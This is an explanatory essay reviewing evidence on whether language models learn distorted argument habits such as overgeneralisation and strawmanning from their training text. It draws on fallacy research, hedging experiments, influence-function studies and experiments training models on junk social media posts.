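# Do language models learn bad habits of argument from their training text?

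## What would it mean for a model to inherit a bad habit of argument?

A language model is a computer program that writes by predicting, piece by piece, how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Developers train them on huge amounts of text, much of it from the public web, which includes careful scholarship as well as forum quarrels, advertising copy and political attack pieces. Models learn facts, grammar and tone from this text, and they might also learn ways of arguing. Many people whose posts are in the training data draw a universal rule from one anecdote, or argue against a caricature of what their opponents believe. A model trained on those posts could do the same when someone asks it a serious question about a different subject.

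Few researchers have directly tested whether language models learn bad habits of argument from their training text. Much of the evidence that seems relevant measures something related, such as whether a model will write a bad argument when a user tells it to, so the terms need careful definition.

### Distorted argument

An argument is distorted if it misstates the evidence or the opponent's position. To see the main forms of distortion, suppose that forty office workers skip breakfast for a month. They lose an average of one kilogram each, and half of them have regained the weight by spring. A dietitian says that people with diabetes should be careful about missing meals.

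| Distortion | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overgeneralisation | The conclusion is wider than the evidence supports | "Skipping breakfast makes people lose weight." |
| Strawmanning | The reply answers a weaker or more extreme view than the one its holder defends | "Dietitians think one missed meal will put you in hospital." |
| Exaggeration | The claim inflates the size of an effect or a danger | "The weight fell off them." |
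| One-sidedness | The argument leaves out relevant evidence for the other side | Reporting the lost kilogram and omitting that half the group regained it |
| Unearned certainty | The wording is more confident than the evidence allows, often because a hedge (a word such as "may" or "possibly") has gone missing | "We now know that breakfast causes weight gain." |

Philosophers discuss most of these as fallacies. The working definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* is "an argument that seems to be better than it really is". A formal fallacy has an invalid structure, whatever its subject. For example, someone might argue that if a diet is dangerous, doctors warn against it, that this diet is not dangerous, and that doctors therefore do not warn against it. The conclusion does not follow, since doctors might warn against a harmless diet because it does not work. *Case-Based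 Reasoning with Language Models for Classification of Logical Fallacies* (Sourati, Ilievski and colleagues, 2023) contrasts formal fallacies with informal ones, which go wrong through incorrect or irrelevant premises.

The distortions in the table are all informal, which makes them hard to count. A program can check whether an argument has a valid form, but recognising a straw man requires knowing what the opponent really holds. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a speaker claims that industrialisation causes global warming, and someone replies that industrialisation does not cause all of humanity's ills. The reply may be true, but it rejects a larger claim that the speaker never made, and the original claim could still be true.

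Overgeneralisation has the same difficulty. Nickerson, in *Common Reasoning Fallacies*, describes it as attributing to a class the characteristics of one or a few of its members. Searching for words like "everyone" and "always" is not enough to find it, because sweeping wording is sometimes fine. Jarrette and Daly, in *Hasty Generalizations*, give the example "smoking causes cancer", which hundreds of studies support and which hardly anyone hears as a claim about every smoker. A claim worded the same way but based on one small trial would be a distortion. A score for overgeneralisation is therefore only as good as the comparison between claim and evidence behind it. Judges can reasonably differ on that comparison, since the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* shows that specialists have not agreed on what separates fallacious reasoning from sound reasoning. Most specialists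 do accept that people can commit fallacies without meaning to, so the question about models can be studied without a theory of what a model intends.

### How developers train a model

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training sets. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the training program goes through a huge body of text and adjusts the weights to make each actual next token more probable. The result is a base model, which continues text well but follows instructions unreliably. Developers can later run the same next-token training on new text, which is called continual pretraining. Fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour by training it on a smaller, chosen dataset. Instruction tuning, for example, is fine-tuning on sample requests paired with good responses. In preference training,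 people or other models compare answers, and the training rewards the kind these raters prefer. Post-training covers everything after pretraining that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

A distortion in a finished chatbot could have entered at any of these stages. For instance, raters who like confident answers could teach a model to drop its hedges even if its pretraining text was full of them.

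### Four things that look alike

Suppose developers continue a model's pretraining on a million angry posts urging everyone to give up carbohydrates. The posters write in capitals, generalise from their own weight loss and accuse doctors of wanting the public fat. Someone then asks the model what a tax study shows and what a critic would say about it. The study found that slightly more shops opened in thirty towns after those towns cut their business tax.

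If the user instead asks for a dirty attack on the study's critics and the model writes one, we learn very little about the diet posts, because models often write such attacks on request anyway. Kanke (2026), in *DeflectBench*, asked four recent models to deflect from a claim by whataboutism (pointing to some other wrongdoing), ad hominem (attacking the speaker) or a red herring (changing the subject). Across 23,990 replies, the share containing at least one fallacy ranged from 47.6% for GPT-5.5 to 99.9% for Grok 4.3. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had the lower rates because they refused about half the requests, while the other two models almost never refused. Two further language models scored the replies and no human checked their labels, so the exact rates are provisional.

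In Kanke's results, Claude Opus 4.7 produced a fallacy in 51.6% of its replies and named the fallacy in 51.2%, much as a teacher does when demonstrating a mistake. The benchmark measures skill and willingness to produce fallacies, which is far from a habit of arguing badly. A model trained only on logic textbooks, which are full of examples of fallacies, might do just as well on it.

The diet posts could also change the model's stance, which is the position it takes on an issue rather than how it argues for it. It might start recommending low-carbohydrate meals, or even favour the tax cut if the posters who hated official dietary advice also tended to dislike taxes. But a model can take a side and still argue for it honestly, reporting that the study covered only thirty towns and giving the critics' case in terms they would accept. A questionnaire that records only which side a model takes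 doesn't measure how honestly it argues.

Style is easier to notice and easier to misread. The retrained model might produce the answer "THIRTY towns, people. That is NOT the whole country." The tone comes from the diet forums, but the reasoning is sound, because a careful reader would want that caveat. A calm, even scholarly, sentence can also overgeneralise, as in "The study demonstrates that business tax cuts create new shops." A classifier that detects anger or rudeness would flag the first answer, although only the second is badly reasoned.

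Habit transfer is the remaining possibility, and the one that the word "inherit" properly describes. It means that a way of arguing learned from training text appears by default, on subjects the text did not cover. Here the user asks a neutral question, and the model answers that tax cuts bring shops back wherever governments try them, and that critics would happily tax every shop out of existence. The diet posts contained nothing about business tax, but the model has carried over their pattern of stretching a small result and caricaturing whoever doubts it.

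To meet this standard, the model must also distort tax studies more than it did before it was trained on the posts, because it may already have been overgeneralising about them.

### Text in the prompt and text in training

One-sided arguments can influence a model through its prompt or its training text, but only training can produce an inherited habit. Training on such arguments changes the model's weights, so it can affect every later conversation. When a user pastes one into the prompt, the weights stay the same and the influence ends with the conversation.

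A prompt can have a large effect on a model's answers. *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2026) tested five models on 30 contested questions about history, politics and religion, first without arguments and then with them. It used 132 arguments, each supporting one fixed side of its question. Each argument was a deliberately plain sentence with no rhetorical devices, checked manually for false information. Depending on the model and the wording, between 0% and 63% of the answers changed from opposed or neutral to agreeing. The 0% result came from a format in which the models stayed neutral almost regardless of what they read.

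Cisneros-Velarde tested whether the models were simply agreeing with whoever was talking by swapping in arguments that belonged to other questions. When asked outright whether it agreed, Llama 3.3 70B did so on 1 of 30 questions with no arguments and on 14 with the right arguments in a single paragraph. It agreed on only 1 when the arguments came from another question in the same class (history for history, say) and on none when they came from a different class, which suggests it was responding to content. In the same format, Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, agreed on 17 questions whether the arguments were the right ones or borrowed from the same class, and on 1 when they came from a different class. Cisneros-Velarde concludes that content explains most of the steering, which seems right for Llama but too strong for Mistral.

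In either case the experiment measures stance. The models gave answers like "yes" or "I disagree", which contain no argument to score for fairness, and the experiment did not train the models.

The LOGICOM benchmark, from *How susceptible are LLMs to Logical Fallacies?* (Payandeh, Pluth and colleagues, 2023), is now mainly of historical interest. A persuader model argued with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over 200 claims, sometimes with a helper model that added fallacies to its messages. GPT-4 accepted 67% of the claims when the persuader used fallacies and 37% when it argued logically; for GPT-3.5 the figures were 37% and 29%. (The paper's headline result is that fallacies convinced GPT-4 69% more often and GPT-3.5 41% more often, but these averages give about 81% and 28%.) Both models are several generations old. Their weights were also fixed throughout, so the debates show how they responded to fallacies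 in a conversation, but not how training on fallacies would have affected them.

A test for habit transfer needs a neutral prompt. If the question about the tax study is written like an angry forum post, the model may give a distorted answer only because it is imitating the question.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Researchers can approach the question in several ways, and the approaches differ in how much they reveal about cause.

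Observing a finished model is the weakest way to find out where a bad habit of argument came from. A researcher gives the model studies to summarise or views to describe, and counts the distortions. This can establish that a habit exists, how common it is, and whether newer models share it, all of which matter to users, but it cannot establish the habit's origin. When chatbot summaries claim more than the underlying research does, for example, the cause could be careless science journalism in the pretraining text, raters who disliked hedges, or a prompt that asked for something short.

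Correlating training data with behaviour would give stronger evidence. Researchers could test whether models trained on more forum text overgeneralise more, or whether a single model argues worst on the subjects where its training text was most heated. A strong correlation would rule out some explanations. But models that differ in their forum text usually differ in size and post-training as well, and heated subjects are often those where the evidence is thin, which would make anyone's arguments worse. Many developers also don't publish their training data, which prevents outside researchers from making these comparisons.

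Influence-tracing methods estimate which training documents did most to make a given answer likely in a single model. A researcher could take the bad answer about the tax study and look for diet posts near the top of the list. Finding them there would be suggestive evidence, and more specific than any correlation. But the estimates are approximate for large models, and a document can rank high because it supplied the vocabulary or the facts rather than the habit. If the model picked up the habit in tiny amounts from millions of posts, there might be no document that stands out.

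The best evidence about cause comes from training copies of one model on different text. Each copy gets the same amount of text and the same training settings, so only the content differs. All the copies then answer the same questions on subjects outside the training text. If one copy argues worse by more than chance would explain, the difference in text caused it. Researchers have run an experiment of this kind with attention-seeking social media posts.

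Such experiments have limits too. They tend to use small models and training text with a high proportion of the kind being tested. A model trained almost entirely on angry posts is weak evidence about one for which such posts are a small fraction of a large and varied training set. An effect found in a base model may also not survive post-training. And two bodies of text rarely differ in only one way. Angry posts about dieting are also shorter and worse spelled than the encyclopedia articles they might be compared with, and any of those differences could cause the harm.

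The cleanest design for the diet example would therefore train one model on the original posts and another on rewritten versions. The rewrites would keep the subject, the side taken and the bad temper, but they would draw only the conclusions each anecdote supports and report the doctors' opinions accurately. If the model trained on the originals then handled the tax study worse, it would be hard to attribute the difference to anything except the way of arguing.

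## How could a habit of argument pass from text into a model?

A model can inherit a bad habit of argument only if its training text contains the habit. Online debate certainly contains bad arguments, although researchers who counted fallacies there reached figures that differ by a factor of more than a hundred. It is harder to explain why training would make a model argue badly when nobody has asked it to.

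### How much bad argument is there online?

The lowest figure comes from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. In *Before Name-calling*, Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2018) found ad hominem attacks in 0.2% of the forum's roughly two million posts. They counted comments as attacks if moderators had deleted them for breaking a rule against rudeness and hostility, and they recovered the deleted text with Reddit's help. Crowd workers then judged 452 comments, about half of which the moderators had labelled as attacks, and agreed with the moderators 87.8% of the time.

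The true rate is probably higher, because the workers found 11 attacks that the moderators had missed. Attacks are so rare that if the moderators overlooked one in just 1% of the other posts, the real total would be about six times the published total. The sample doesn't show how many they missed overall, because Habernal and colleagues deliberately picked unflagged comments that resembled the attacks.

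At the other extreme, *Dummy Grandpa, do you know anything?* (Patel, Mukherjee and Mondal, 2022) classed 31.23% of 265,000 comments on the debating site CreateDebate as ad hominem. The site leaves moderation to whoever started the debate, which probably explains much of the gap. The method also differed, because Patel and colleagues trained a classifier on 7,242 Change My View comments, half of them attacks, and used it to label the whole site. The classifier was right on 83% of test comments from the Reddit data, and its labels on CreateDebate matched those of human annotators 94% of the time.

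Errors of this size tend to inflate the count of any category that makes up less than half of the comments, because more comments can be wrongly included than wrongly left out. If the classifier was equally likely to err in both directions, the true share would be about 29% at the higher of those two accuracies and 22% at the lower. Both are still more than a hundred times the figure for Change My View.

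Patel and colleagues also found a group of very active users who attacked someone in more than half of their comments. In a corpus (a body of text collected for training or research), each person counts in proportion to how much they write, so these users would count for more in a training corpus than in a survey of the site's members.

Neither percentage measures how often people distort an opponent's view, because an insult such as "little buddy", one of the examples from Change My View, need not misrepresent that view.

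Ramponi, Daffara and Tonelli (2025), in *Fine-grained Fallacy Detection with Human Label Variation*, studied fallacies in 1,440 Italian Twitter posts about migration, climate change and public health. Two expert annotators marked every passage that fitted one of 20 fallacy types. They discussed their disagreements over five rounds, correcting mistakes but keeping differences of interpretation. On average, each annotator marked one hasty generalisation for every six posts and one straw man for every 26. The posts were among the most liked and shared of their month, so these rates may not hold for ordinary posts.

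Loaded language, appeals to emotion and name-calling made up half of the 11,064 marks in that dataset. Hasty generalisation, strawmanning and cherry-picking (using only the findings that suit one's position) made up 6%. But models train on tokens, and a straw man takes up about 36 of them, compared with about 2.5 for a loaded word. Measured by length, the three emotional devices make up about 23% of the marked text and the three faults of reasoning about 14%.

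Annotators often disagree about what counts as overgeneralisation. Sahai, Balalau and Horincar (2021), in *Breaking Down the Invisible Wall of Informal Fallacies in Online Discussions*, searched a year of Reddit comments for replies that named a fallacy, assuming that these replies usually accused the previous commenter of committing it. Two crowd workers judged each accused comment, and an expert settled their disagreements. Across eight types of fallacy, they upheld 1,708 of 3,358 accusations. The workers agreed least about hasty generalisation. On Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.38 for hasty generalisation and 0.64 for appeals to authority.

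These figures don't measure how common fallacies are on Reddit, because Sahai and colleagues looked only where someone had already complained of one. They do show that online text contains objections to bad arguments as well as the arguments themselves, which a simple count of fallacies would miss. A model trained on a whole Reddit thread learns to predict both the hasty generalisation and the reply that points it out.

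A model's training text, including its political make-up, depends on what its developers collect and filter. For instance, a developer who copied only the public pages of Change My View would miss the attacks that moderators had deleted.

### What next-token training rewards

For each token in the training text, the training program calculates a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability p that the model gave to the token the writer actually used:

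loss = −ln(p)

A model that gives the correct next token a probability of 0.9 gets a loss of 0.11, and one that gives it 0.01 gets a loss of 4.6. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over the corpus.

The formula contains no term for whether a sentence is true or an argument is fair. For example, suppose a diet forum has many posts that begin "I gave up bread and lost three kilos, so". In 70% of them the writer continues "it works for everyone", and in the other 30% "it might be worth a try". For simplicity, suppose each ending is a single token.

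| Probability the model gives to "it works for everyone" | Average loss on these posts |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.64 |
| 30% | 0.95 |
| 70% | 0.61 |

The model with the lowest loss overgeneralises exactly as often as the forum does. If a model produced the cautious ending more often than the forum does, its conclusions about diets would be sounder, but it would predict the forum's text less accurately, so training would push it towards the forum's ratio.

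Models pick up knowledge in the same way. When a chemistry textbook describes a reaction, a model that has learned some chemistry will predict the next words better. The training program has no setting for absorbing the chemist's knowledge while ignoring the dieter's mistakes. To predict both kinds of text well, the model has to use the context to tell which kind it is continuing.

### An invented example with two kinds of writer

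Suppose careless writers, who overgeneralise and caricature their opponents, wrote 30% of the documents in a corpus, and careful writers wrote the rest. All the figures in this example are invented.

Suppose that, of 1,000 documents, 300 are careless and 700 are careful. If 4% of the careless documents and 1% of the careful ones begin with "Hot take", that makes 12 careless documents and 7 careful ones. A model that has learned these proportions should therefore continue a prompt beginning "Hot take" carelessly 12 times out of 19, or 63% of the time.

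Now suppose the prompt looks like an exam question, as 1% of the careless documents and 10% of the careful ones do. That leaves 3 careless documents and 70 careful ones, so the chance of a careless continuation falls to 4%.

In general, if c is the careless share of the corpus and r is how many times likelier the prompt is to come from a careless writer than from a careful one, then

chance of a careless continuation = cr / (cr + 1 − c)

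Further training on careless text could raise c. The table shows what happens if it rises from 30% to 90% and nothing else changes.

| Prompt | r | Careless share 30% | Careless share 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hot take" | 4 | 63% | 97% |
| Neutral, equally likely from either kind of writer | 1 | 30% | 90% |
| Exam question | 0.1 | 4% | 47% |

With a careless share of 30%, the model argues badly mostly when a prompt looks like the start of a rant. It argues well when the prompt looks like an exam, so a test with only exam questions would miss its bad habits. At 90%, the model argues carelessly by default, on nearly all the neutral prompts and almost half of the exam questions.

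The model in this example could already argue like a careless person after the words "Hot take", and the further training only made it do so more readily in other contexts. If real models work like this, a fairly small amount of extra training might have wide effects, and training on careful text might reverse them just as easily.

A change in r would also matter. If careless writers took up the format and tone of exam answers, both kinds of writer might become equally likely to produce an exam prompt. The chance of a careless continuation after that prompt would then rise from 4% to 30%, even with no more careless text in the corpus. Angry posts in capitals may therefore do less damage than their tone suggests, because that tone differs from the tone of the prompts people use for serious questions. A press release that overstates a finding in calm, formal English is similar in tone to those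 prompts.

The example leaves out that people can be careless about one subject and careful about another. Someone who generalises from their own weight loss may read a tax study well. Angry diet posts could teach a model the broad lesson that the writer of any text it continues is probably careless, or the narrow lesson that people are careless when they write about diets. Either lesson would help it predict the diet posts, so the loss on those posts gives little reason to favour one. But only the broad lesson would change what the model writes about business tax.

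There are reasons to expect that a model trained on careless arguments about one subject will argue at least somewhat more carelessly about others. Blogs and long forum threads often contain one person's opinions on several subjects, so a model could lower its loss by treating carelessness as a trait of the writer that persists across subjects. Researchers have also found "persona" features inside models that behave somewhat like such a trait. Training experiments are the way to test how far the carelessness spreads in practice.

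### Phrases that change a model's answers

If models use wording as evidence about what kind of text they are continuing, a few extra words should change their answers to the same question. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) tested this in *Navigating the Grey Area* with 50 phrases that express certainty or doubt, or cite a source. They put each phrase after a trivia question, such as "I think it's" or "I'm certain it's" after "What is the capital of France?", and let the model finish the sentence.

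On 53 questions about capital cities, GPT-3, an early base model, got only 14% right after "We realize it's", but 100% after many other phrases. This was the most extreme case, and the paper's headline claim that accuracy varied by more than 80% is based on it. On a general trivia set, accuracy was 42% after "I'm certain it's" and 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's".

GPT-3 gave better answers after expressions of doubt, which seems odd. Averaged over four sets of questions, it got 47% right after phrases that weakened a claim and 40% after phrases that strengthened it. The difference was smaller in GPT-4, the most capable model in the study, which got 82% right after weakening phrases and 79% after strengthening ones. Current models may respond differently.

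Zhou and colleagues looked for an explanation in the Pile, a large public corpus for pretraining. They counted expressions of certainty and doubt in its section from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Hedges such as "I think" and "it could be" appeared 436 times per million words in answers and 222 times in questions. Expressions of certainty were more common in questions, with 280 per million words compared with 104 in answers. A model that learned this pattern might treat a hedge as a sign that someone is about to answer, and a confident phrase as a sign that someone is describing a problem they can't solve.

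The counts support this explanation better for hedges than for certainty. Most of the certainty phrases in the questions are "I know", which people asking for help probably use to say what they have already understood. Without "I know", certainty phrases are equally common in questions and answers, at about 34 per million words. Hedges are still about twice as common in answers as in questions after "I think" is left out. The list of counted phrases also didn't include "We realize it's", so the counts can't explain the worst score in the experiment.

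Zhou and colleagues also found that confident wording in the Pile often doesn't express confidence. In a sample of 100 questions containing "I'm sure", 34 writers used the phrase to admit ignorance or show that they belonged to the group, as in "I'm sure it's a simple error". Of 100 uses of "100%" outside computer code, only 3 expressed complete certainty, and many were phrases like "I'm not 100% sure". A model trained on such text could easily learn to use confident wording when it has no grounds for confidence.

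In a smaller experiment, the researchers put examples in GPT-3's prompt that added a confident phrase to an answer only when the model had given the correct answer a probability above 50%. GPT-3 then added confident phrases to some of its own answers, but it got 80% of those right, compared with 79% of the rest. It did better with hedges, getting 74% of its hedged answers right and 83% of its unhedged answers.

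These findings fit the idea that models learn links between wording and context from their training text. They don't demonstrate it, because Zhou and colleagues didn't train any models on text with different patterns of hedging. They also scored one-word answers to trivia questions, which contain no argument to distort. The confident phrases in the main experiment came from the prompt, so the drop in accuracy doesn't show that GPT-3 was overconfident by default.

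### Do models learn procedures or passages?

To apply the same habit of argument to topics as different as bread and business tax, a model would need to have learned something more general than memorised passages, such as a procedure for getting from one striking case to a universal rule.

Mathematics offers some evidence that models learn procedures from pretraining text. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) estimated which documents had most affected the answers of two Cohere models, one with 7 billion weights and one with 35 billion. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones. The mathematical questions involved two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, finding the slope of a line through two points, and solving simple equations.

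The exact way to measure a document's influence would be to remove it, train the model again from the beginning and see how the answer changed. That is far too expensive to do for millions of documents, so the researchers used an approximation called an influence function:

influence of document x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ is the model's weights. The last part, ∇L(x, θ), describes how the loss on the document changes as the weights change, and so which way training on it would push them. The middle part, H⁻¹, adjusts for the total training loss rising steeply when some weights move and hardly at all when others do. The first part, ∇f(θ), describes how changes in the weights would affect the model's prediction of the answer. A score of 1 means that the document raised the natural logarithm of the answer's probability by an estimated 1, which makes the answer about 2.7 times as likely.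 Ruis and colleagues divided each score by the answer's information content, −ln(p), to compare long answers with short ones.

The researchers scored 5 million documents, a sample of about 2.5 billion tokens from the pretraining data. The 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions put to the smaller model and 30% of those put to the larger one. For the mathematical questions, they contained the answer twice with the smaller model and never with the larger. A search found intermediate results for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions in documents outside the top 500, so the answers weren't simply missing from the sample.

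The documents that mattered for the mathematics questions often showed how to do that kind of problem. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's 100 most influential documents included some that gave the method for finding a slope in code or equations. The same was true of the smaller model for 16 of the 20. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, which used different numbers. To check whether this was only because the questions were worded alike, the researchers tested similarly worded questions that needed no calculation, and mostly found no such pattern.

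Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models combine procedures from many documents and rely less on any single document than they do for facts. The study ignored the data used for fine-tuning, although the models that answered the questions had been fine-tuned. Ruis and colleagues also acknowledge that their sample may have missed rare documents that mattered more, but they argue that the top-ranked documents were plainly relevant to the problems, which would be a strange coincidence if the real influences lay elsewhere. That argument seems persuasive for slope problems, where the method is easy to recognise on the page.

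The study looked at mathematics, so applying its findings to argument is an inference that calls for caution. The researchers chose kinds of problem that the models got right at least 80% of the time, so they were mostly tracing the sources of sound procedures. Nothing about the next-token loss obviously makes faulty procedures harder to learn, but the study didn't test any.

The other reason is that influence mostly stayed within one type of problem. Documents that helped a model find one slope tended to help it find others, but Ruis and colleagues found little correlation between different types of mathematical question. Whether a habit of argument would spread from diet to tax may depend on how similarly a model treats the two cases. The habit could carry over easily if overgeneralising from a diet anecdote and from a tax study are like finding two slopes with different numbers. If they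 are more like arithmetic and slopes, a model could train on many bad arguments about diet and still read the tax study as well as it did before.

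## Does training on attention-seeking social media posts damage reasoning?

Training on short, popular social media posts makes at least some language models worse at reasoning, largely because they start answering without working through the problem. Posts chosen for exaggeration and sensational style more closely resemble distorted argument, but training on them did much less damage, and on the main reasoning test it did no more damage than training on ordinary web pages.

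The evidence comes from *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, a 2025 paper by Xing, Hong and colleagues, who trained copies of the same models on different sets of Twitter posts. They tested whether a trait of the training text can change how a model handles unrelated subjects. That is part of what must happen for a model to pick up bad habits of argument from its training text, though the study didn't test how models argue.

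### How the experiment worked

The researchers started with four models that had already been post-trained: Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion weights, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 0.5B and Qwen3 4B. They took the training text from a collection of a million public Twitter posts.

Each copy first went through continual pretraining on about 1.2 million tokens of posts, roughly as much text as ten novels. According to the version of *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!* submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference, each copy trained on its posts three times. Some copies trained only on junk posts, some only on control posts, and some on mixtures of the two.

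Every copy then had instruction tuning on 5,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of requests and responses. Without this step, a copy might fail a test simply because it had stopped following instructions. Before this tuning, the Llama copy trained on short, popular posts scored 30 out of 100 on a retrieval test, and its control copy scored 81. Afterwards they scored 72 and 91. Much of the original difference was therefore due to a failure to follow instructions.

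On science questions that the models answered directly, however, instruction tuning widened the gap between the two copies from 5.2 to 7.1 points. Xing and colleagues' conclusion that the junk harmed more than the ability to follow instructions seems reasonable.

The main reasoning test, ARC-Challenge, has 1,172 multiple-choice questions from school science exams. The researchers ran it both with direct answers and with a prompt asking the model to think step by step. A table in the paper mistakenly describes ARC as visual puzzles on grids, which is a different benchmark with the same initials. The retrieval test, RULER, checks whether a model can find and combine facts scattered through about 4,000 tokens of text.

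### Two definitions of junk

The first definition, M1, classifies posts by length and engagement, regardless of content. A post counted as junk if it had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes in total. The control posts had more than 100 tokens and, in the latest version of the paper, no engagement. Each copy trained on 1.2 million tokens, which amounted to more than 40,000 posts for the junk copy and fewer than 12,500 for the control copy.

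The second definition, M2, does depend on content. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, labelled posts as junk if they contained conspiracy theories, exaggerated or unsupported claims, clickbait, misinformation, spam or boasts about an enviable lifestyle, or were too short to have any substance. It labelled posts as high-quality if they were accurate, informative or clearly reasoned.

Three graduate students labelled a sample of posts by the same criteria as GPT-4o-mini, and 76% of its labels matched theirs. The counts in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!* show that the students considered 86 of the 141 posts high-quality, so a program that gave every post that label would have matched them 61% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.49 for these counts, indicating moderate agreement.

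M2 is the closer of the two to distorted argument, but only loosely. Its list includes exaggeration and unsupported claims but not strawmanning or one-sidedness. An advert for trainers would count as junk under M2, while a fluent caricature of an opponent might pass as thoughtful commentary. The high-quality set also contained many long political posts, and nobody checked how fairly they argued.

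### How the scores changed with the dose

The table shows how Llama 3 8B scored on ARC-Challenge when it reasoned step by step. Without any training on tweets it scored 77.2.

| Share of junk in the training posts | Short, popular posts (M1), original version | Short, popular posts (M1), revised version | Sensational or superficial posts (M2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.9 | 72.1 | 76.6 |
| 20% | 73.4 | 71.2 | 77.6 |
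| 50% | 68.2 | 69.3 | 77.3 |
| 80% | 67.2 | 64.1 | 77.6 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 57.2 | 67.7 |

The project page for *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!* still shows the original M1 figures. They differ from the revised figures because the first version of the paper allowed control posts to have up to 500 likes and other reactions, while the revision required them to have none. The total fall is 14.9 points in the revision, down from 17.7, which doesn't change the conclusion.

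Each increase in the dose of short, popular posts lowered the score. This pattern makes it less likely that the result was a fluke of one training run.

The sensational posts produced no such pattern. Llama scored as well after training on 80% junk as it had before training on any tweets, but about 10 points lower when all the posts were junk. With 1,172 questions, chance can move a score by a point or two, so the small differences between 0% and 80% are not evidence of an effect. If sensational posts affect real models in the same way, they should do little harm to exam performance as long as some better text is mixed in.

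But exam performance may not reveal the habit, as in the invented example of careful and careless writers. If a prompt that looks like an exam question were 100 times likelier to come from a careful writer, the formula from that example would give careless continuations 4% of the time when 80% of the training text is careless, and 100% of the time when all of it is. A sudden drop in exam performance as the proportion of careless text reaches 100% is therefore compatible with a habit that would show up at much lower proportions on ordinary, neutral prompts. The researchers didn't use such prompts.

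### Ordinary text did damage too

Any further training can make a finished model worse, so Xing and colleagues added two comparisons to the revised paper. They trained Llama on the same amount of C4, a large collection of cleaned web pages, and separately on a random sample of tweets.

| Llama 3 8B's further training text | ARC-Challenge, step by step | RULER (retrieval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 |
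| High-quality posts | 76.6 | 93.8 |
| Long posts with no engagement | 72.1 | 89.7 |
| Sensational or superficial posts | 67.7 | 86.2 |
| Random posts | 66.8 | 76.4 |
| Web pages (C4) | 66.6 | 90.3 |
| Short, popular posts | 57.2 | 71.0 |

The researchers found that training on short, popular posts led to clearly worse reasoning than training on web pages or random tweets. Sensational posts are more relevant to distorted argument, but Llama reasoned about as well after training only on sensational tweets as it did after training on ordinary web pages.

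The 8.9-point gap between the sensational and the high-quality posts is therefore hard to interpret. Exaggerated claims may have damaged the model, or the high-quality posts may have been unusually good at preserving its abilities. The sensational posts did some harm, since the copy trained on web pages did better on retrieval and on science questions answered directly (45.2% right, compared with 42.6%). But these results are weak evidence that exaggeration in particular harms reasoning.

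Length may also account for some of the gap. Posts that GPT-4o-mini labeled high-quality tended to be longer (the correlation between length and label was 0.46), and extreme brevity was one basis for labeling a post junk.

### Thought-skipping

The researchers had GPT-4o-mini sort Llama's wrong answers to the step-by-step questions into five types of error. Three count as thought-skipping: giving an answer with no reasoning, reasoning without a plan, and making a plan but not finishing it. The other two are faulty logic and factual error.

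After training on short, popular posts, Llama got 501 of the 1,172 questions wrong. It gave no reasoning in 74.8% of those failures, according to the paper's detailed breakdown (the main text gives 84%). Another 10.6% had no plan and 1.2% had an unfinished one, bringing the total for thought-skipping to 86.6%. Factual errors made up 11.8% and faulty logic 1.6%, or about eight questions.

The classification can't show how often the model's logic was bad, because an answer counted as faulty logic only if it contained a plan, and at least 85% of the failures didn't. Most of the original Llama's failures also contained no reasoning, so the junk training mainly added more failures of a kind the model already made.

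The scores fit this explanation. When Llama answered the science questions directly, the copy trained on short, popular posts scored 4.6 points below its control. The gap grew to 14.9 points when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, which suggests that the junk copy benefited less from reasoning. The two formats are scored slightly differently, so this comparison is rough.

Very few people work through a problem in a post of under 30 tokens, so it isn't surprising that a model just trained on 40,000 such posts becomes quicker to answer. More interestingly, the change appeared on school science questions, which look nothing like viral tweets, and survived a round of instruction tuning, so something the model learned from the posts did carry over to another subject by default.

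The models picked up a habit of skipping their reasoning, which is different from reasoning badly. A model that leaves out its working might plausibly also overgeneralise more, because it spends no time comparing the claim with the evidence. But the study did not test how models summarise a finding or describe an opponent's view. A model could answer every ARC question correctly and still caricature the critics of a tax cut, or do badly on ARC's science questions and describe those critics fairly.

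### Popularity and length

The short, popular posts differed from their controls in both popularity and length, so the researchers also tested each separately. The table shows how much worse Llama did after training on the junk posts than on the matching controls.

| Test | Short posts compared with long ones | Popular posts compared with ignored ones | Both differences together |
|---|---|---|---|
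| ARC-Challenge, step by step | 10.0 | 16.6 | 14.9 |
| RULER | 16.9 | 13.7 | 18.7 |
| Compliance with harmful requests (AdvBench) | 28.6 | 6.4 | 20.8 |

Post length mattered most for retrieval and for compliance with harmful requests, while popularity had more effect on reasoning. In a separate breakdown, the copy of Llama trained on short posts chosen without regard to popularity got 402 questions wrong and gave no reasoning in only 29.8% of them. Brevity alone therefore doesn't explain why Llama skipped its reasoning so often after training on the full junk mixture.

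The popularity result is the most puzzling part of the study because the model never saw the like counts. It could only have responded to something in the wording that correlates with popularity. Length and quality aren't obvious explanations, since popularity had almost no correlation with length (0.08) or with GPT-4o-mini's quality labels (0.07). The result is also the researchers' best answer to the objection that the study only confirms "garbage in, garbage out", because popular posts weren't noticeably worse by the usual standards of quality. The researchers suggest screening training posts by popularity as a possible safeguard.

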